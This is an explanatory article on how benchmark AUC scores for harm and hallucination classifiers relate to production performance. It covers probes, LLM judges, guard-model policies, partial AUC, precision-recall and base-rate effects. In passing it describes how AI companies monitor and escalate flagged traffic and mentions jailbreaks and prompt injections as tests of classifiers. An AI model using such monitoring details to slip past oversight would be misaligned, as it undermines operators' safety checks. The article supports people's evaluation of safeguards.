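# Benchmark AUC scores for hallucination and harm classifiers, and how far they carry over to production traffic

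## Classifiers, scores and the step from test to use

A safety classifier, or detector, is a program that scores how likely a text is to have some unwanted property. One such property is harm, as when a chatbot explains how to build a bomb. Another is hallucination, which means language-model output that is false or that its source does not support. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use harm classifiers to screen users' requests and the models' answers. Hallucination classifiers check summaries, answers to questions and text that a model writes from retrieved documents.

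Researchers usually test a classifier on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled texts, and report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the classifier gives a random text with the property it is meant to detect a higher score than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Inferring from a benchmark AUC of 0.95 that a classifier will do well on production traffic, the real conversations that a deployed system handles, requires several assumptions. Any of them can be false even if the 0.95 is accurate.

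### What goes in, and what a flag sets off

The simplest input to a classifier is a single prompt. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, separates input guards, which screen the prompt before the model gets it, from output guards, which screen the answer before the user gets it. An output guard can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Other classifiers, such as those in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), take the prompt and answer together. The input may also include text that no user typed. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's checks also cover files, stored memory and web search results, so a document can trigger one.

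A classifier usually outputs a number between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and every text that scores above it is flagged. Some classifiers produce a new score after each token (a word or piece of a word). Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, do this so that an answer can be flagged partway through. Other classifiers output a verdict instead of a score. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, describes guard models that label a prompt safe, controversial or unsafe, and add a harm category for the last two.

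The harm done by a mistaken flag depends on what the flag triggers, which can range from a short delay for a second check to a ban that loses a customer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that pauses an answer while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Accounts that pass a set level of risk may go to deeper automated review and in certain cases to a human reviewer, and OpenAI may suspend or ban them. Anthropic often uses a softer measure. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the request goes to a model with weaker biology skills. On Anthropic's Opus models, the user also sees a notice of the switch, though attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked outright. For a suspected hallucination, a warning beside the answer may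 be enough.

### Four kinds of classifier

**Trained text classifiers** are models trained on labeled texts to predict the label from the words alone. They vary greatly in size. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one with 0.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and compares it with guard models of 7 to 27 billion. The training examples need not come from real users. For its biology classifier, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow or block, then develops training data from those rules.

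**LLM judges** are general-purpose language models instructed to classify text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) append the text to a fixed prompt, pass both to a Gemini model, and extract the verdict from its reply. A judge needs no training of its own, and an operator can change the definition of harm by editing the prompt. The drawback, Kramár and colleagues note, is that using a model as capable as the one being monitored to check every interaction could double the bill. Judges also supply the labels for benchmarks.

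**Probes** use the inner workings of the monitored model. As a language model processes a text it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies the activations x_j at each token j by a list of learned weights w and averages over the n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

The monitored model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. But it needs access to the model's internals and is specific to one model, so OpenAI trains separate probes for each. Operators often combine a probe with a language-model judge. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, texts with very low probe scores pass, texts with very high scores are flagged, and only the uncertain ones in between go to the judge, which requires more computation.

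**Uncertainty methods** look for hallucinations by comparing several answers to the same question. If a model gives a different date each time, it is probably guessing. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 hallucination detectors, includes two well-known examples. SelfCheckGPT tests whether the additional answers support or contradict the first. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. In its simplest form, with p_k as the share of answers in group k, the score is −Σ p_k log p_k. Ten answers that all agree score 0, and ten that all differ score log 10, or about 2.3. These methods need no labelled training data, but the operator pays for every additional answer. They measure consistency rather than truth, so a model that repeats the same false date ten times gets the best possible score.

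### Hallucination against a source and against the world

That last case shows that the word "hallucination" is ambiguous. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, distinguishes source faithfulness, which is support from the document or retrieved material that the model received, from factuality, which is consistency with knowledge about the world. An answer can have one without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the document gives 2001 as Google's founding year and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the document. An answer of 2001 would have been faithful but wrong. A law firm that wants summaries of its own contracts cares about faithfulness, while the maker of a general-knowledge assistant cares mostly about factuality.

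Papers define the types of hallucination differently. In an older usage, which *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) follows, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds material that the source does not support. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead use "intrinsic" for any conflict with the input, including unsupported additions, and "extrinsic" for inconsistency with the model's training data. Under their definitions, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. Bang and colleagues therefore classify TruthfulQA, a popular test built around common human misconceptions, as a factuality benchmark, while Li and colleagues use it as a benchmark of hallucination detection. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence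 in LLMs?* (2026) points out that differences in results across such benchmarks partly reflect different definitions rather than different methods.

### Harmful requests, harmful answers and written policies

"Harm" is also ambiguous, because it can describe the prompt or the model's answer. In an example from *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), someone asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps. The request is equally harmful in both cases, but only the second answer is harmful. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues ran 6,000 prompts from four public collections through seven openly available models and obtained 41,944 usable pairs of prompt and answer. About 53% of the prompts carried a malicious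 label, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. The prompt and answer labels agreed for 50.46% of the pairs.

Some of that gap comes from the labels. In two of the four collections, "malicious" meant a prompt injection, an attempt to override the system's instructions, which need not request anything dangerous. But Mishra and colleagues found that most of the disagreement came from malicious prompts that received safe answers. So classifiers of requests and classifiers of answers have different targets, and benchmarks differ in which they test. Among the benchmarks in *GLiGuard*, Aegis 2.0 and OpenAI Moderation supply prompts, BeaverTails supplies answers, and HarmBench supplies both.

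In either case, somebody has to decide what counts as harmful, in practice by writing a policy. The policy behind Llama Guard, a widely used family of guard models, is a set of categories. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) reproduces many of them, and they define harm as a property of the answer, such as "Responses that enable, encourage, or endorse the commission of violent crimes". Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for user messages that allows "benign mentions" of sensitive topics, so a user may ask about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history but not how to build a pipe bomb. The WildGuard policy, which *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes in the judge's prompt, ends with an instruction to mark anything "harmful by common sense" that the listed categories miss.

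These policies differ on ordinary cases. Llama Guard has a category for specialized financial, medical or legal advice, which seems to include an accurate answer about the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Nothing on the Artificial Analysis list covers that topic. Policies also change over time. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the constitution to allow benign uses. With the retrained classifier, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. The correct label for the same question about lab results has therefore changed from blocked to allowed.

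### Four counts and four rates

Once a policy and a threshold are set, every text falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it has the property and whether the classifier flags it. A text is positive if it has the property and negative if it does not. Mishra and colleagues trained a version of Llama Guard on their own data and tested it on 6,998 pairs of prompt and answer. The following counts can be calculated from the rates they published.

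| | Harmful (positive) | Not harmful (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 218 | 73 | 291 |
| Not flagged | 31 | 6,676 | 6,707 |
| Total | 249 | 6,749 | 6,998 |

*Recall*, or the true-positive rate, is the share of positives that the classifier flags (218 of 249, or 87.6%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of negatives that it flags (73 of 6,749, or 1.1%). Some sources report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are positive (218 of 291, or 74.9%). *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all texts that are positive (249 of 6,998, or 3.6%).

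Recall and precision are easy to confuse, but they are calculated from different parts of the table. Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single column, so neither depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. Precision uses a row, which includes both columns, so it changes with that ratio. Many papers also report F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high; here it is 0.81.

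All the counts are for a single threshold. Raising the threshold can only reduce the numbers of true and false positives, so recall and the false-positive rate fall or stay the same. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold.

### How a benchmark comes together

To benchmark a classifier, researchers collect texts, label them, run the classifier over them, and summarize the results in one number. *OpenHalDet* is a typical hallucination benchmark. Li and colleagues took questions and tasks from 17 existing datasets, ranging from trivia to summarization and computer code, and had language models produce the answers. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each answer with reference answers and marked it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The researchers dropped the abstentions, treated hallucinations as the positives, and computed the AUC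 of each detector's scores.

Harm benchmarks follow the same steps with very different data. Artificial Analysis used three datasets. ToxicChat has 5,083 usable prompts that real people typed into a public chatbot demo, and human labellers marked about 7% of them as toxic. WildGuardTest has 1,699 prompts, some synthetic and some written by people. XSTest has 450 handmade prompts, 200 unsafe and 250 safe but containing words that often appear in unsafe requests. Artificial Analysis computed F1 on each dataset and averaged the three scores with equal weight, so a handmade XSTest prompt counts about eleven times as much in the average as a real user's prompt from ToxicChat.

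Belikova and Rykov describe a benchmark as a bundle that includes a distribution of texts, a set of possible labels, a rule for applying them and a metric. They write the score as S(d; B), a function of both the detector d and the benchmark B, so on their account a detector has no score independent of a benchmark.

AI companies build similar private test sets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that its misuse monitor had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The test set included borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations derived from production, other conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic conversations for behaviour that OpenAI had not yet observed in production.

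### The inference

Suppose, then, that a classifier has a high AUC on some benchmark. The argument from there to a deployment decision goes roughly like this:

1. The AUC reflects how well the classifier does at the thresholds that the operator will use.
2. Positives are common enough in real traffic for flags to be worth acting on.
3. The benchmark's labels mean what the operator means by harm or hallucination.
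4. The classifier responds to that property and not to a shortcut, some other feature of the test set that happens to predict the label.
5. Real traffic resembles the test set.

Therefore, the classifier will work in production.

Here, a classifier "works" if it catches enough of the positives without raising more false alarms than the operator can accept. If a premise is false, the classifier may still work, but the benchmark score is no longer a good reason to think so.

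The premise about thresholds is needed because an operator runs a classifier at one or two thresholds, not at all of them. Alfano and colleagues chose a threshold that flags at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* run at a far stricter threshold, with a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The premise about the frequency of positives has more to do with the traffic and the consequences of a flag than with the classifier, so the same classifier could suit one product and be useless in another.

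The law firm described earlier would learn little from a benchmark that labels answers by whether they are true about the world. A classifier can also score well by using a shortcut. If the hallucinated answers in a test set happened to be longer than the correct ones, a program that only counted words would get a high AUC.

Test data can differ from production traffic in topic, language, conversation length, and whether people are trying to get past the classifier. Kramár and colleagues built their evaluation around such differences. They trained their probes on fairly short inputs, then tested them on very long prompts and on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), because a deployed Gemini model would receive both.

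## What the area under the curve measures

A small example shows how the AUC combines a classifier's results at every threshold into one number, and what gets lost on the way.

### Building the curve

Suppose a harm classifier scores seven texts. The three harmful ones get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four harmless ones get 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold above 0.9, the classifier flags nothing, so recall and the false-positive rate are both zero. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged harmful text adds a third to recall, and each newly flagged harmless text adds a quarter to the false-positive rate.

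| Threshold drops past | Label of that text | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | positive | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | negative | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | positive | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | negative | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.4 | positive | 3/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.3 | negative | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | negative | 3/3 | 4/4 |

The ROC curve joins these points, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. Here it steps up for every positive and right for every negative. A perfect classifier's curve would rise to the top before moving right, and a random guesser's would stay near the diagonal.

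The area under the staircase consists of four columns, one for each negative, each a quarter wide. A column's height is the recall when the threshold passes that negative. The heights are 1/3 for the negative at 0.8, 2/3 for the one at 0.5, and 1 for those at 0.3 and 0.1. They add up to 3, so the area is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

Each height is also the share of positives that score above that negative. For instance, only one of the three positives scores above 0.8, so the first column is 1/3 high. The average height is therefore the share of all positive–negative pairs in which the positive scores higher. The positive at 0.9 scores above all four negatives, the one at 0.7 above three and the one at 0.4 above two, which makes 9 of the 12 pairs, or 0.75 again.

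If a positive and a negative have the same score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally. Half of the rectangle lies under the diagonal, so a tie counts as half a correct pair. Writing s₊ for the score of a random positive and s₋ for that of a random negative, the general rule is

AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Ties are common when the scorer is an LLM judge. For example, the judges that Alfano and colleagues tested gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100.

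ROC curves were first used to detect radar signals, according to *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011), a paper on a software package for drawing them. The interpretation of the area as a measure of ranking came from psychology. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) credit Green and Swets (1966) with proving that the area equals the chance that an observer, given one sample of noise and one of signal plus noise, correctly identifies which is which. The proof does not depend on how the scores are distributed. Bamber (1975) connected the area to the Wilcoxon statistic, which was already used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another.

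Hanley and McNeil illustrated this with a reader who rated 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale. Pairing each normal scan with each abnormal one gives 2,958 pairs. The reader ranked 2,487 pairs correctly and tied 310. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC was (2,487 + 155)/2,958, or 0.893. In *The Use of the Area under the ROC Curve*, Bradley (1997) later examined the AUC as a measure for machine-learning algorithms.

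### What the number leaves out

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can compute it without choosing a threshold, which is a large part of its appeal. Hand (2009) attacks the AUC in *Measuring classifier performance*, but grants that it is objective in the sense that different researchers will get the same number from the same data.

AUC also doesn't depend on whether the scores are calibrated. Halving all seven scores in the example leaves the AUC at 0.75, but a threshold of 0.5, which used to flag three texts, now flags none. This makes AUC convenient for comparing detectors whose scores are on different scales, such as a probe that outputs a number between 0 and 1 and a semantic-entropy method whose scores can exceed 2. But a high AUC is not evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm. An operator who replaces a classifier with a new version that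 has the same AUC still has to choose a new threshold.

The AUC also doesn't depend on prevalence. Replacing each of the four negatives with a hundred copies gives 400 negatives and still three positives. The false-positive rate at every threshold stays the same, and so does the AUC, but precision at a threshold of 0.6 falls from 2 correct flags out of 3 to 2 out of 102.

The AUC's insensitivity to label balance helps when comparing test sets but is a limitation in production. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares hallucination detectors on six test sets, four with equal numbers of each label and two split roughly one to two. It uses the AUC as its main metric partly because label balance does not affect it. With precision or F1, some of the difference between two sets would have come from their shares of hallucinated answers. In production, the share of harmful texts in the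 traffic largely determines how many flags will be correct, and the AUC carries no information about that share. The insensitivity also requires that any added negatives resemble the existing ones, because new kinds of harmless text can change the curve.

Finally, Hanley and McNeil emphasize that the area gives equal weight to recall and specificity, and doesn't account for the real mix of patients or how serious false positives are relative to false negatives. They regard this as a virtue, since it separates how well an imaging system can discriminate from what a hospital should do with the result. That separation is reasonable for researchers, as long as somebody considers how serious each kind of error is before deployment.

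### From an AUC to recall at a fixed false-positive rate

The AUC is also the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, as *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* mentions. In half of that range, the classifier flags most harmless texts. An operator who tolerates a false-positive rate of 0.1% uses only the lowest thousandth of the range.

Getting from the average to a point on the curve takes an assumption about the curve's shape. The usual one is the binormal model, in which the scores of positives and negatives both follow bell curves. Let the positives have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the negatives μ₀ and σ₀. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Colak, Mutlu and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic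 Tests*, give the formulas:

a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ and b = σ₀/σ₁

recall at false-positive rate t = Φ(a + b Φ⁻¹(t))

AUC = Φ(a/√(1 + b²))

If the two bell curves have the same spread, b is 1 and the formulas combine into

recall = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUC) + Φ⁻¹(t))

For an AUC of 0.95, √2 Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 2.326. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so the two terms cancel and recall is Φ(0), or 50%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the second term is −3.090, and recall falls to Φ(−0.764), or 22%.

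| AUC | Recall at 5% false positives | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | over 99% | 98% | 90% |

Even a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 may miss almost four-fifths of harmful texts at a strict threshold. Raising the AUC from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles recall at that threshold.

Real curves can differ a lot from this table, and the assumption of equal spread is particularly fragile. At an AUC of 0.95, recall at 0.1% false positives is 62% if the positives' scores are twice as spread out as the negatives', but 0.6% if the negatives' scores are twice as spread out as the positives'. A tail of high-scoring harmless texts, such as defensive security questions that resemble attacks, pushes a classifier toward the second case.

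Statisticians disagree about how well the binormal model fits. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* dismisses it as a theoretical model that real data do not follow, especially in small samples. Hanley and McNeil found that it agreed reasonably well with data from psychology and medical imaging. Colak and colleagues simulated a thousand datasets of each of several shapes and sizes. When the scores were skewed, fitting bell curves gave biased AUCs at every sample size, but counting pairs did not. However, they fitted the curves to the raw scores, and Robin and colleagues explain that the model only requires that some order-preserving rescaling makes both groups bell-shaped. A logarithm would have made the skewed scores in that simulation normal. Even so, the formula is good for a rough estimate of recall, and a measured recall should be used instead whenever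 there is one.

### Crossing curves and partial AUC

The curves of the two lopsided classifiers with an AUC of 0.95 cross at a false-positive rate of about 11%. The classifier with widely spread positives has the higher recall below that rate and the lower recall above it. Hand points out that when curves cross, the classifier with the larger area can be worse at almost every threshold anyone would use. Crossing is also common, because researchers tend to compare similar classifiers. Hand cites a 1998 study in which Provost and colleagues examined ten datasets and found only one where a single classifier was at least as good as its rivals along the whole curve.

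An obvious remedy is to measure only the part of the curve that matters. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, worked out how to do this for a chosen range of false-positive rates. The raw area is hard to read, though. Up to a false-positive rate of β, a perfect classifier has an area of β and a guesser has β²/2, so up to 10% the best possible result is 0.1. The standardized version, which *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* writes out, restores the familiar scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection:

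standardized partial AUC = ½ [1 + (partial area − β²/2)/(β − β²/2)]

Robin and colleagues standardized the partial area under the curve for a neurological scale used to predict which patients would do badly after a brain haemorrhage. The raw area up to a 10% false positive rate was 0.031. Over that range, chance gives 0.005 and a perfect classifier gives 0.1, so the standardized value is ½ (1 + (0.031 − 0.005)/(0.1 − 0.005)), or about 0.64.

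The ranking of safety classifiers can depend on the measure used. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI compared their cyber-misuse probe with three LLM judges on requests from CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests. They used 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless requests from a test of needless refusals.

| Classifier | AUC | Standardized partial AUC, up to 10% false positives |
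|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's probe | 0.962 | 0.867 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (judge) | 0.957 | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (judge) | 0.953 | 0.893 |
| Kimi K3 (judge) | 0.948 | 0.877 |

The probe has the highest AUC and the lowest partial AUC. The partial AUCs correspond to an average recall of about 75% for the probe and 77% to 80% for the judges at false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. A company choosing by AUC would pick the probe, but if it cared only about low false-positive rates and had enough computing power, it would pick a judge.

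The reversal is not quite certain. The standard errors are 0.004 or 0.005 for the AUCs and 0.009 to 0.012 for the partial AUCs, so the gap between the probe and the nearest judge in each column is only about one standard error. DeepSeek's 0.026 lead over the probe in partial AUC is more convincing than Kimi's 0.010 lead.

The same data allow a check on the binormal conversion. At one of its thresholds, the probe flagged 2.0% of the harmless requests and caught 67.6% of the harmful ones, close to the 68% that the equal-spread formula predicts from the probe's AUC. The formula fails for Kimi K3. That judge caught 57.6% of the harmful requests while flagging only one of 750 harmless ones, and the formula predicts 24%. One flagged request is too few for a reliable false-positive rate, but even if the true rate were 0.5%, the prediction would rise only to 39%. A reader who had only the two AUCs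 would have badly underestimated the judge at strict thresholds.

A weakness of partial AUC is that someone has to choose the range of false-positive rates. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes an example from McClish's work with CT scans, read with and without the patient's history. The ROC curves for the two kinds of reading differed significantly at a false-positive rate of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%. Even an upper limit of 10% is a hundred times the rate a strict operator would accept. Someone who already knows the acceptable rate should ask for recall at that rate.

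### Precision-recall curves and F1

Plotting precision against recall as the threshold moves also focuses on the top of the ranking. For the seven texts, precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/5 as the threshold passes each positive in turn. Averaging those values, one common way to compute the area under this curve, gives 0.76. With a hundred copies of each negative, the average drops to 0.34, while the AUC stays at 0.75.

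Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend the precision-recall curve when negatives greatly outnumber positives. Their simplest example is a classifier with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%. Its precision is 0.6 on ten positives and ten negatives, but 0.33 on five positives and fifteen negatives. Its point on the ROC curve is the same in both cases, so the curve doesn't show that two-thirds of the flags are wrong in the second case.

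The drawback is that the area under the precision-recall curve depends on prevalence. Random guessing gives an area equal to the prevalence, which is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.09 on a set with one positive for every ten negatives, so a score of 0.6 is poor on the first set and impressive on the second. The curve accurately predicts future performance, as Saito and Rehmsmeier say it does, only if the test set has the same prevalence as the place of use. On an artificially balanced benchmark, neither the precision-recall curve nor the ROC curve shows what precision will be in production, and the precision-recall curve is easier to misread.

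McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and reject the idea that imbalance is a reason to prefer the precision-recall area. They searched over 1.5 million papers for the origin of this advice and found that people often repeated it without a citation or attributed it to papers that did not argue for it. Their own analysis rewrites both areas in terms of false-positive rates. Let t be the score of a random positive, FPR(t) the false-positive rate with the threshold there, F(t) the share of all texts that score above t, and π the prevalence. Then, with E for the average over positives,

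AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(t)/F(t)]

F(t) is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives false positives there more weight. Among the seven texts, a negative scoring 0.8 sits directly above a positive scoring 0.7, and a negative scoring 0.5 sits directly above a positive scoring 0.4. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from 9/12 to 10/12. Swapping the higher pair raises the precision-recall area from 0.76 to 0.87, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.81.

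On this account, the choice of metric depends on which mistakes are worse, whatever the prevalence. If false alarms are worse than misses, errors among the highest-scored examples matter most, and the precision-recall area suits the task because it gives them the most weight. If misses are worse, the important errors are positives with low scores, which the precision-recall area weights least. McDermott and colleagues also found a fairness problem. In simulations with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, selecting models by precision-recall area favoured the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version the other group's AUC fell. For a harm classifier, the groups might be languages, and the neglected group would be the language with few harmful examples in the test set.

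Both curves need a score for every text. A guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" gives one recall and one false-positive rate, which is a single point. F1 needs nothing more than that point and the prevalence:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Because F1 can be computed from labels alone, it is the natural choice for comparisons that include label-only models. This is why guard-model papers report F1, while papers on probes and uncertainty methods report AUC. A label-only model gives a single point on the ROC plot, and the area under the lines joining that point to the plot's bottom-left and top-right corners is (1 + recall − false-positive rate)/2. This area is not comparable with an AUC from graded scores, because it treats all flagged texts as tied with one another, and all unflagged texts likewise. If an operator can see the probabilities that a guard model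 assigns to its possible outputs, the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score and give a full curve.

F1 depends on prevalence too. The version of Llama Guard that Mishra and colleagues trained had an F1 of 0.81 on a test set with 3.6% harmful answers. With the same recall and false-positive rate on a set that was half harmful, its F1 would be 0.93. F1 also implicitly fixes a threshold, usually the one the model's developer built in. A low F1 may mean that the model cannot separate harmful texts from harmless ones, or only that its developer chose a more cautious threshold than the one that would score best on the benchmark.

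### The objection from costs

The AUC has advantages over other metrics for comparing methods because it needs no arbitrary threshold and its scale means the same thing on every test set. Hand disputes the second advantage, arguing that the scale differs even between two classifiers on a single test set.

The argument starts with an operator who knows what each kind of mistake costs. For any ratio between the two costs, some threshold makes the total loss as small as possible. If a missed bomb recipe is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold will be low. An operator who is unsure of the ratio can take the smallest loss for each plausible ratio and average them, giving more weight to the likelier ratios. Hand showed that the AUC amounts to such an average. With π₁ and π₀ as the shares of positives and negatives, the expected loss is

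L = 2π₀π₁(1 − AUC)

This equation holds if each threshold is weighted by how often the classifier produces scores at that level. The weights then come from the classifier, when they should come from the operator's beliefs about costs. Ranking two classifiers by AUC therefore means assuming different costs for each. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then declaring the person with the larger number taller. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) acknowledges that Hilden had noticed the problem in 1991.

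Hand's replacement, the H measure, uses the same cost weights for every classifier. It is 1 − L/L_max, where L is the classifier's loss and L_max is the loss of a classifier that cannot separate the classes. The original default puts most weight on roughly equal costs for misses and false alarms, which Hand admits is partly arbitrary. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend a later default that depends on the class sizes. If 1% of cases are positive, its weights peak where a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. Under either default, H changes with prevalence, so it lacks the comparability across test sets that made the AUC attractive.

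Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the ranking interpretation still holds, because the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative does not depend on costs. They also trace the shifting weights to Hand's assumption that operators always find the best threshold for their costs. If an operator instead uses a random test case's score as the threshold, and every cost ratio is equally likely, the expected loss is 2π₀π₁(1 − AUC) + (π₀² + π₁²)/2. This loss falls linearly as the AUC rises, and the cost weights are the same for every classifier.

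Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that the AUC validly measures how separable two classes are, but they argue that its ranking interpretation is hardly relevant to most classification problems, because cases do not arrive in pairs with one known to come from each class. A chatbot company, for example, gets one request at a time and has to decide what to do with it.

I think Flach and colleagues show that the AUC can be coherent, but their argument doesn't help an operator.

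A company that caps false alarms at 0.1% deliberately sets its threshold near the top of the ranking, not at a randomly drawn case. McDermott and colleagues distinguish comparing methods before the costs and threshold are known from deploying a method, which requires someone to settle both. The ranking interpretation is enough for comparing methods. For deployment, the shifting weights probably matter less than the fact that curves cross, so the classifier with the larger area can be the worse one at the chosen threshold.

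### Confidence intervals on small test sets

An AUC from a benchmark is an estimate, and many benchmarks are small. Hanley and McNeil give an approximate standard error for an AUC of θ from n₊ positives and n₋ negatives:

SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)]/(n₊n₋)}

Q₁, the chance that two random positives both outscore a random negative, is approximately θ/(2 − θ). Q₂, the chance that a random positive outscores two random negatives, is approximately 2θ²/(1 + θ).

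Most of the datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used have about 500 items, a fifth of them reserved for testing. With 50 positives, 50 negatives and an AUC of 0.91, the formula gives a standard error of 0.03 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to 0.97. The two best detectors on one of those datasets scored 0.915 and 0.911, a difference too small to show which is better with so few test items. The study calculated its own intervals by recomputing the AUC on random resamples of the data. These are narrower, at ±0.024 on average, but that is still six times the difference between the two scores.

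Telling two good classifiers apart takes a lot of data. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 positives and 176 negatives for each classifier. For AUCs of 0.95 and 0.96, their formula gives about 3,000 of each. These numbers assume that each classifier gets its own sample. Benchmarks normally run both classifiers on the same texts, which requires fewer examples because an unusually hard text affects both scores. But this reduction applies only if researchers use a statistical test designed for paired data. Robin and colleagues include several such tests in their software.

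Partial areas are less certain still, because they depend on the few negatives with the highest scores. The neurological scale with a standardized partial AUC of 0.64 had a 95% interval from about 0.56 to 0.74, based on 141 patients. With 50 negatives, the false-positive rate moves in steps of 2 percentage points, so recall at a 1% false-positive rate can't be measured. Even the 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval give steps of 0.13 points, which are too coarse to measure recall at a 0.1% rate.

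## Rare positives, thresholds and false alarms

A harm classifier and a hallucination classifier with the same AUC can differ greatly in the share of their flags that are correct, because that share depends on the threshold and on how common positives are.

### From recall to precision

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Out of all texts, the classifier correctly flags a share πR and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)F. Precision is the correct part of the total:

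precision = πR/(πR + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' rule applied to flags. The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged text is positive = [π/(1 − π)] × (R/F)

The first factor depends on the traffic, and the second depends on the classifier and its threshold. Under the equal-spread formula, a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 has 50% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, so a flag multiplies the odds by 50. Suppose an operator runs such a classifier on a million conversations.

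| | 1 in 1,000 is harmful | 1 in 10 contains a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Positives caught | 500 | 50,000 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,000 |
| Precision | 4.8% | 84.7% |
| Share of unflagged conversations that are positive | 0.05% | 5.3% |

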